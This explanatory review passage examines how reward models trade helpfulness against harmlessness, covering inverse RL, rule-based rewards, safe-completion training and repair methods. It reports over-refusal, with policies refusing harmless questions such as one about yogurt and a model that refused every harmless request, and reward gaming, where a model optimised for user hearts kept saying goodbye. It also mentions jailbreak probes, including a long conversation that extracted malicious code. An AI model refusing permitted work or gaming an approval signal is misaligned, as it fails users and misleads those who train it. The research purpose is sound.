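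*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found a similar gap in a harmlessness reward based on the same data. Policies that weighted this reward heavily refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the reward was higher for these refusals. Independent reward models scored these policies' answers lower on both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas in a real trade-off the policies would have gained some harmlessness. The problem didn't appear with BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful.

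Missing information doesn't so easily explain why rewards trained on both kinds of data still got most of the dangerous prompts wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this to interference between the two aims. They found that the neurons most active for each aim overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in a reward trained on both kinds of data lowered its accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests.

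They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-aim reward into the mixed reward. On safety tests, the two transplants tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. Their agreement score was −0.5, where −1 means always opposite and 1 means always the same, while random neurons scored 0.375. On helpfulness tests, the score was about −0.04, which indicates almost no conflict.

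There are two reasons to expect less interference elsewhere. Helpfulness comparisons outnumber harmlessness comparisons by almost three to one in the data that Bai and colleagues collected. If the public version has similar proportions, the mixed rewards mostly learned about helpfulness. The models were also tiny by current standards, and size seemed to help. On held-out comparisons, the smallest SmolLM2 reward trained on both aims was about 6 points less accurate than the average of its single-aim counterparts. The gap was 4 points for the middle size and 1 point for the largest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. That largest mixed reward was right on 69% of the dangerous prompts and 98% of the Should Refuse prompts. (The GPT-2 models show no such trend.)

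### When one of the rewards is users' approval

In the experiments so far, helpfulness and harmlessness had separate sets of labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a signal from real users, the heart that people can add to an answer they like from Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these hearts.

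This reward works much like the discriminators described earlier, with users' hearts marking the good answers, although it wasn't inferred from demonstrations. It sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users seldom respond warmly to a refusal. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. Either the classifier missed many of them, or the reward had also learned from ordinary friendly replies to give refusals low scores.

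Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards at once. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and raised the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | Fell |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | Fell by a similar amount |

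Safety fell even though the model had a dedicated safety reward and its own set of adversarial prompts, so missing information can't fully explain the loss. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated. This looks like a real conflict, since some users want things that a safe model shouldn't give them.

But the numbers don't fit a simple conflict either. Hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, yet helpfulness fell by 16%. If hearts conflicted with safety, tripling the weight on hearts should have lowered safety noticeably further, but it didn't. The researchers attribute the losses to a limited training budget, where effort spent on one reward isn't available for the others. That fits the fall in helpfulness, but safety should then also have dropped more at the higher weight.

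Users' approval is also a poor measure of helpfulness. People often gave hearts to friendly farewells, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8% as optimisation for approval increased. In some conversations, the most heavily optimised model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. A reward that measures helpfulness poorly can therefore conflict with safety even if helpfulness itself doesn't.

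### A policy that became safer without safety data

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that training a model harder for helpfulness made it safer, which is evidence against a general conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned the model on helpful demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a reward learned from helpfulness comparisons. Neither the comparisons nor the reinforcement learning prompts contained requests for unsafe content.

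For a medium-sized model, the share of answers without disallowed content rose from 71.1% after fine-tuning to 84.9% after reinforcement learning. The share of harmless requests that it answered slipped from 97.3% to 95.6%. (The published table of raw results has these two columns the other way round, but the headings seem to be swapped. A model that the text describes as very safe and prone to over-refusal would otherwise be the reverse.)

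Mu and colleagues guess that the model was safer because helpfulness data generally encourage politeness, which may go together with safety. Their measurements neither confirm this nor rule it out. Neither version of the model ever refused in the ideal style, a brief apology and a statement that it can't help, but a long, courteous refusal would fail that test too. In one example, a larger model trained the same way responded to a request for bomb-making instructions by apologising, declining and offering to help with something else. The researchers marked this down as judgemental.

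A general increase in refusals is a less likely explanation, because the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety improved by almost 14 points, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell by only 1.7 points, a difference small enough to be noise.

The reward itself also doesn't seem to have favoured refusals. When Mu and colleagues used it to score ideal refusals, clumsy refusals and disallowed answers to the same harmful prompts, the scores overlapped so much that they showed no ranking among the three. This training also included no unsafe requests, so the reward never scored an answer to one. The improvement must have been a side effect of changes in how the model answered ordinary prompts.

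This is good evidence that optimising for helpfulness doesn't have to reduce safety. But OpenAI's helpfulness reward would have been close to useless for choosing among answers to harmful requests. A reward with no preference is still better than one that strongly favours the wrong answers, as those trained by Tanwar and Atanasova did. OpenAI's reward model may have done better because it was about as large as GPT-4, but its training data and the answers it scored were also different.

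The spillover was limited. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, the large helpful-only model avoided disallowed content 69.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a model also trained on human safety labels. The helpful-only model also wrote malicious code after a long conversation designed to get around its caution.

Adding those human labels seemed to trade helpfulness for safety. According to human raters, the share of answers without disallowed content rose from 93.6% to 100%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 84.7%. When the team replaced the human labels with a reward based on explicit rules (covered in the next section), both figures were about 97%. Most of the lost helpfulness therefore came from the particular safety data rather than from making the model safe.

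An earlier mistake by the same team shows how this can happen. Their first batch of human safety data made up 1% of the reward's training data, but the model trained with that reward refused every harmless request in the test set. The batch had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, so the reward never properly learned that refusing a harmless request is wrong. The team added refusals of harmless requests, marked as poor answers, and the next model no longer refused everything.

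### Whether the trade-off persists in newer models

Recent evidence is mixed. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies models that use tools to carry out tasks, such as changing a patient's medication. In these tasks, safety means checking the records or asking the user before doing something risky, and seldom means refusing. Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, or for both together. An evaluator model scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3.

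Plaut found that training models for helpfulness after safety did little damage to their safety. On average, these models kept 84% of the safety advantage that models trained only for safety had over models trained only for helpfulness. When helpfulness training came first, later safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

Across all the training runs, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). Training on both aims together gave a result on the same line. This looks like the trade-off we would expect if the two aims really conflict.

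But the tasks don't require that trade-off. In Plaut's training data, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), and some models did well on both. GPT-5 scored 2.49 for helpfulness and 2.62 for safety, while the untrained open models scored no higher than 1.80 for safety with the same evaluator. An agent that gathers information before it acts can often get full marks on both.

At least some of the information was also in the training data, but the models failed to learn it. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, a shortage of data or a deeper interaction between safety and helpfulness. A shortage of data is a serious possibility because far fewer pairs differed clearly in their combined score than in safety or helpfulness alone.

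*SHARD* (2026) is more encouraging. Its method has models reframe answers, with the aim of making the answers both safe and helpful, and then fine-tunes the models on them. In comparisons of harmlessness, the fine-tuned and original models tied more than 91% of the time, except for one version of Mistral 7B that learned from another model's answers. A tie only means that a model stayed about as safe as it was, and these models already had some safety to preserve, which a reward inferred from scratch may not have.

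### How far each explanation fits

Missing information explains most of the evidence about reward models. Training on mixed data made rewards much better at judging safety and only slightly worse at judging ordinary helpfulness, and several apparent trade-offs shrank or disappeared when developers supplied missing examples or rules. Interference could reasonably explain the trade-offs that remained in small models, and perhaps the results from Plaut's agents. Real conflict seems confined to particular requests, such as the one for the senator's address, and to rewards like Meta's hearts that reinforce something other than good help.

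Demonstrations should make conflict even less of a problem. When one person labels helpfulness and another labels harmlessness, they can disagree about which of two answers is better. A demonstration contains a single answer, so its writer has already decided how to balance the two aims for that prompt. But the demonstration doesn't show how the writer would have balanced them for a slightly different request, which is again missing information.

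The experiment proposed earlier could test this with one more control. Replacing 4,000 of the 20,000 helpful demonstrations with safe ones removes a fifth of the helpful data, which could lower $H$ even without a conflict. The control would be a reward inferred from the remaining 16,000 helpful demonstrations alone. If the reward inferred with the added safety demonstrations ranked ordinary answers as well as the control did, the safety data would not have reduced helpfulness. If it ranked them worse, and the gap didn't shrink with a larger model, that would be evidence of a real conflict.

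## What restores the safety preference, and at what cost?

If a reward lacks a safety preference because the demonstrations never showed one, the simplest remedy is to add demonstrations that do. Other remedies add what demonstrations can't supply, such as unsafe answers for comparison or a separate judgement of what is safe. The usual drawback is over-refusal, which only some of the researchers who developed these methods measured.

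### Demonstrating refusals

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards using only demonstrations of refusal. They collected 1,000 harmful prompts for each of seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. A language model then wrote the demonstrations, each with a few very short reasoning steps and a refusal. They inferred a separate reward for each category by maximum-likelihood IRL, using the model's ordinary answers as contrast samples.

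The full method, DR-IRL, trains the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DR-IRL multiplies each update by a difficulty coefficient:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)} \times \frac{\sigma(\bar g_{\text{trimmed}})}{\sigma(\bar g)}.$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much the policy's answer differs in meaning from the demonstrated refusal, and $\bar\delta$ is the average for the category. The average reward gap between demonstrations and the policy's answers is $\bar g$, and $\bar g_{\text{trimmed}}$ is the same average without outliers. A prompt therefore counts more when the policy's answer is unlike the refusal.

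The table shows the effect of adding each part. StrongReject scores resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 0 to 1. WildChat supplies toxic prompts from real users.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat prompts refused | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.405 | 47.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO, ordinary reward | 0.811 | 55.6% | 82.4% |
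| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO, inferred rewards | 0.892 | 67.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full DR-IRL | 0.936 | 74.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | None | 0.381 | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | GRPO, ordinary reward | 0.516 | 56.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | GRPO, inferred rewards | 0.596 | 72.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Full DR-IRL | 0.880 | 81.5% | 89.7% |

The inferred rewards made both models safer than the ordinary reward did, without hurting their performance at math. But the ordinary reward came from a general mixture of preference data, so the improvement may be due to the 7,000 new demonstrations rather than to IRL. Training a preference-based reward on the same prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

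Difficulty scaling raised the StrongReject score by about 4 points out of 100 for Llama and 28 for Qwen. The gain for Qwen is hard to explain, because the scaling coefficient can't change the updates much. If $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, the coefficient's first factor can range only from about 0.68 to 1.46, and the second should stay close to 1 unless there are extreme outliers.

Including refusals in the data seems to matter more than using a separate reward for each of the seven categories. With a single reward for all categories, Llama still scored 0.918 on StrongReject and refused 71.5% of the WildChat prompts, and training took about 100 GPU-hours instead of 120.

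Cheng and colleagues also tested the inferred rewards directly, which few others have done. Their rewards scored the demonstrated refusal above the model's own reply for 91.1% of prompts, compared with about 81% for a reward model from OpenAI. This result may overstate how well the rewards judge safety, because the test closely resembles the training task and may even use the same prompts. The demonstrations also have an unusual format, with clipped reasoning steps followed by a separator, so a reward could recognise them without judging safety. And when the model's own reply was also a safe refusal, ranking the demonstration higher counted as correct even though the ranking had nothing to do with safety.

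The biggest gap in the evaluation is the lack of a clear measure of over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues test on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts, but report only a refusal rate and treat a higher rate as better. Their other tests cover skills such as mathematics and factual recall, where few questions look dangerous.

Over-refusal is likely. In the earlier two-number example, one step on a dataset of only harmful prompts gives a score of +0.4 to refusing a harmless request. DR-IRL's demonstrations also refuse prompts that deserve a discussion. To create them, the researchers asked the model why it had refused each prompt, even if it wouldn't have refused. Faced with the claim that rural children aren't as smart as city children, the model blamed a "language barrier". A better answer would have explained why the claim is wrong.

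A developer could reduce this risk by mixing in ordinary demonstrations and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Small amounts of safety demonstrations were often enough to change fine-tuned policies, so refusals needn't make up most of the dataset.

### Learning limits separately from goals

A demonstrator may be pursuing a goal within limits, and a single reward has to represent both. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer only the limits. Their method, CoCoRL, assumes that the demonstrators have different, unknown goals but all stay within the same limits.

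Suppose three safe drivers are heading for different places. For each one, a researcher records the average speed and the share of time spent too close to the car in front:

- driver A averages 50 km/h and is too close 4% of the time
- driver B averages 60 km/h and is too close 2% of the time
- driver C averages 40 km/h and is never too close.

Suppose also that each hidden limit caps some weighted sum of these two numbers. Someone who drove like A, B and C on a third of trips each would average 50 km/h and be too close 2% of the time. Since none of the three drivers breaks a limit, the blend can't break one either. The same holds for every point in the triangle between the three drivers, which CoCoRL takes as its safe set:

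$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\pi : f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i),\;\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}.$$

Here $f(\pi)$ is the list of averages for policy $\pi$, and $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ are the demonstrators. A policy outside the set might be safe, but the demonstrations can't guarantee that it is. The developer can then give the car a new goal and look for the best policy inside the set.

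Lindner and colleagues prove that ordinary IRL can't always give this guarantee. Imagine a rule that allows drivers to use a residential shortcut on at most half of their trips. The best legal policy might use it exactly half the time. A reward that makes this policy optimal has to value both routes equally, but then taking the shortcut every time is also optimal. (This proof doesn't carry over directly to language models trained with a KL penalty, which have a single optimal policy that usually mixes several answers.)

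In a simulated intersection, the researchers demonstrated only left and right turns, then asked for a policy that went straight. IRL-based policies mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely when that increased their reward. CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits and performed well after about 200 demonstrations. When the search found no policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the intersection, which is the driving equivalent of over-refusal.

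The method doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. It needs a list of measurable features whose weighted sums define the limits, and there is no agreed list for harmful text. The number of corners in the safe set can also grow exponentially with the number of features, so a long list could require a huge number of demonstrations. Because the limits apply to averages, they might allow an occasional bomb recipe as long as most answers were harmless. The method also requires every demonstration to be safe.

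If helpful demonstrations never contain dangerous instructions, the safe set excludes such instructions, which is an advantage over a reward that doesn't settle whether they are acceptable. But if the demonstrations also contain no refusals, the safe set excludes refusals too, and the policy would have to respond to every harmful request with something that neither refuses nor helps.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) fits flat boundaries in a language model's internal representations instead of using hand-chosen features, assuming that concepts such as harm correspond to directions in those representations. According to *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), these boundaries separate safe from unsafe representations and can be used to steer outputs without changing the model's weights. Fitting these boundaries presumably requires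 unsafe examples too, so safe demonstrations alone would no longer be enough.

### Adding a separate safety score

Mu and colleagues leave the helpfulness reward as it is and add a second score based on written rules. A language model acts as the grader and answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologises, criticises the user or contains disallowed content. The grader's probabilities become features $\phi_i$, and the total reward is

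$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt in their safety set. For a prompt that calls for a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with disallowed content. The rules determine which answer in any pair is better, and fitting minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big).$$

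This loss is zero only when the better answer's total reward is at least one point higher than the worse answer's, so it pushes the weights to correct any mistakes the helpfulness reward makes. In PARED, by contrast, demonstrations set the harmlessness feature's weight and could leave it near zero.

The rules also rank complying above refusing for harmless requests that mention dangerous subjects. On the harmless XSTest prompts, the final model avoided refusing 99.5% of the time, the same as the model trained only for helpfulness. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, it avoided disallowed content 96.0% of the time, far more often than the helpful-only model. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

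Another experiment by the same team shows why safe demonstrations may not be enough if the reward doesn't measure safety. After fine-tuning on demonstrations that included ideal refusals, a medium-sized model refused in the ideal style 56.2% of the time. That rate fell to zero after reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward alone, but rose to 76.7% when the rule-based score was added to the reward. The two rewards differed less in the share of answers without disallowed content, which was about 89% with the helpfulness reward alone and 94.5% with the added score.

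The method needs little human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions, and a laptop can fit the weights in a few minutes. But the grader has to be accurate. With the smallest grader, the combined reward was wrong in 32.7% of comparisons on harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% with the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Someone also has to write the rules, which is easier for refusals than for, say, essay quality.

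### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies the helpfulness score by a safety score instead of adding the two. The table compares the product with two sums. It uses the first section's invented scores for the child's question about the pipe and adds a vague list of weapons.

| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | $h + s$ | $4h + s$ | $h \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
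| Detailed list of weapons | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Vague list of weapons | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

The plain sum ranks both refusals above both lists. But it scores the detailed list higher than the vague one, so a policy that rarely refuses would learn to give more dangerous answers. If helpfulness counts four times as much, the sum ranks the detailed list above even the best refusal. The product always ranks the detailed list last, because multiplying every helpfulness score by four doesn't change the order.

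The product is sometimes less strict about safety than the plain sum. An answer that scores 0.6 on both helpfulness and safety has a product of 0.36, which is higher than the 0.3 for a completely safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.3. Under the plain sum, the safe answer scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. When both scores lie between 0 and 1, a completely safe answer that outscores another under the product also outscores it under the sum.

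A developer also can't directly multiply a demonstration-derived reward by a safety score. PARED's reward is never above zero, so multiplying it by a safety score of 0 would give the most dangerous answers the highest possible reward. The developer would first need to convert the reward to a positive scale, for example by using the discriminator's probability $D$ instead of its logarithm.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with ordinary refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more useful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

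Human reviewers, who saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the other model's. They judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But the automatic grader found that this model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

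Helpfulness on harmless prompts rose slightly. The researchers give no separate over-refusal rate, but a hard refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score, so more refusals of harmless prompts should have lowered the average. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the fine-tuning demonstrations also changed. They taught the model to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives.

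### Repairing a reward that already exists

A developer can also find the pairs that a trained reward gets wrong and train it further on them. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncensored language model to search for these failures by building prompts that combine a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert asks for help making a deepfake, supposedly to show a jury the dangers of fake video.

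The uncensored model also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. If the reward model scores the harmful answer too highly, the pair goes into the repair data. The repair data also includes cases where the policy wrote a harmful answer and the reward model gave it a high score. To protect other abilities, Liang and colleagues add general helpfulness data and a dataset of harmless requests that look harmful.

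*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* relabels pairs instead of searching for failures. It starts from a pool of 100 safety rules, since many rules are irrelevant to any given pair. (A rule about sexual harassment doesn't help to judge advice on putting out a fire.) A small model picks the five rules that best satisfy

$$\max_{\text{five rules}}\; \sum_i \Big( |\psi_i(x,y_A) - \psi_i(x,y_B)| + \gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i) \Big),$$

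where $\psi_i$ is an answer's score under rule $u_i$, and the second term favours rules related to the prompt. A larger model scores both answers on these five rules, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one. The researchers used 1,000 such pairs to train a reward model called RAMO.

Both teams started from strong preference-trained reward models in the Skywork series and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

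| Subset | Before ARES | After ARES | Before RAMO | After RAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Refusals Offensive | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 95.5 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 97.4 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 78.7 | 94.8 | 77.2 | 91.2 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 95.2 | 93.4 | 96.4 | 93.2 |

Most of the improvement came on Do-Not-Answer, where ARES fixed about 22 of the 136 prompts and RAMO about 19. On the other three subsets that call for a refusal, ARES fixed about 9 prompts in total and RAMO about 7. Both methods did worse on the harmless prompts in the last row, where ARES made about 5 more mistakes out of 250 and RAMO made 8 more. ARES changed the scores for chat and reasoning by less than half a point.

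RAMO's performance depended heavily on how the pairs were labelled. When GPT-4 picked the better answer in the same pairs, the resulting reward scored 79.4% on Do-Not-Answer, compared with RAMO's 91.2%. The researchers also relabelled 5,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs and trained one reward on the new labels and another on the original human ones. The new labels raised accuracy on Do-Not-Answer from 72.8% to 90.1% but lowered accuracy on harmless prompts from 94.0% to 89.6%. With only 1,000 relabelled pairs, accuracy on harmless prompts was 91.6%, so over-refusal seems to grow with the amount of safety data.

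ARES still takes fairly little compute. The search for failures took 9 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and repairing the reward took another 2.5. But both repairs began with rewards that already scored refusals above dangerous answers at least 95% of the time. A reward that had learned to score compliance higher would probably need more pairs, and the repair might do more damage elsewhere.

### Matching the remedy to what is missing

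The remedies differ in whether they add harmful prompts, unsafe answers to compare with, or a judgement of safety from outside the demonstrations.

| Remedy | Harmful prompts | Unsafe answers for comparison | Outside judgement | Over-refusal measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-IRL | Yes | Only if the policy writes them | No | No |
| CoCoRL | No | No | Only in the choice of features | No, but the driving tests recorded stops |
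| Rule-based rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe-completion training | Yes | Only if the policy writes them | Yes | Indirectly |
| ARES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-adaptive rules | Yes | If one of six models writes them | Yes | Yes |

DR-IRL was the only language-model method that involved a reward inferred from demonstrations. The others could probably be combined with such a reward, but these papers don't test that. A developer could also add repair pairs while inferring the reward, as AIHF does with ordinary preference pairs, though a large set of helpful demonstrations might outweigh them.

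### How to check a reward before relying on it

Developers can look for a missing safety preference in three steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. Count the refusals in the demonstrations. Read about 1,000 at random and note how many prompts are harmful, how many answers refuse, and how many avoid harm in some other way. If none of the 1,000 avoids harm, the true share is probably below 0.3%. Sort the examples by type of harm, because a dataset can contain many refusals about weapons and none about self-harm. Then read the contrast samples for the harmful prompts. If those answers are all safe too, the reward has little to learn from the comparison, and adding unsafe answers will help more than adding further refusals.

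2. Score the reward separately on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look dangerous, since an average can hide a failure on either. Use prompts that played no part in training. Have the same model write the safe and unsafe answers, as Mu and colleagues did, so that writing style doesn't give the answer away. Include limited answers and refusals with alternatives, and record the gaps between scores as well as the order. If the demonstrations pass the first step but the reward fails this one, consider a separate safety score or targeted repair.

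3. Train a policy on the reward and test its answers to both kinds of prompt. Compare it with the policy before training, and repeat the test at several points, because results vary during reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues averaged five checkpoints for this reason. If the reward will select answers instead, check the highest-scoring of N samples at the largest N that the developer plans to use. Read the failures to see how dangerous they are. Any unsafe answers can serve as new contrast samples or repair pairs, but the second step then needs repeating, since a repair that fixes them may also make the reward favour refusing harmless requests.
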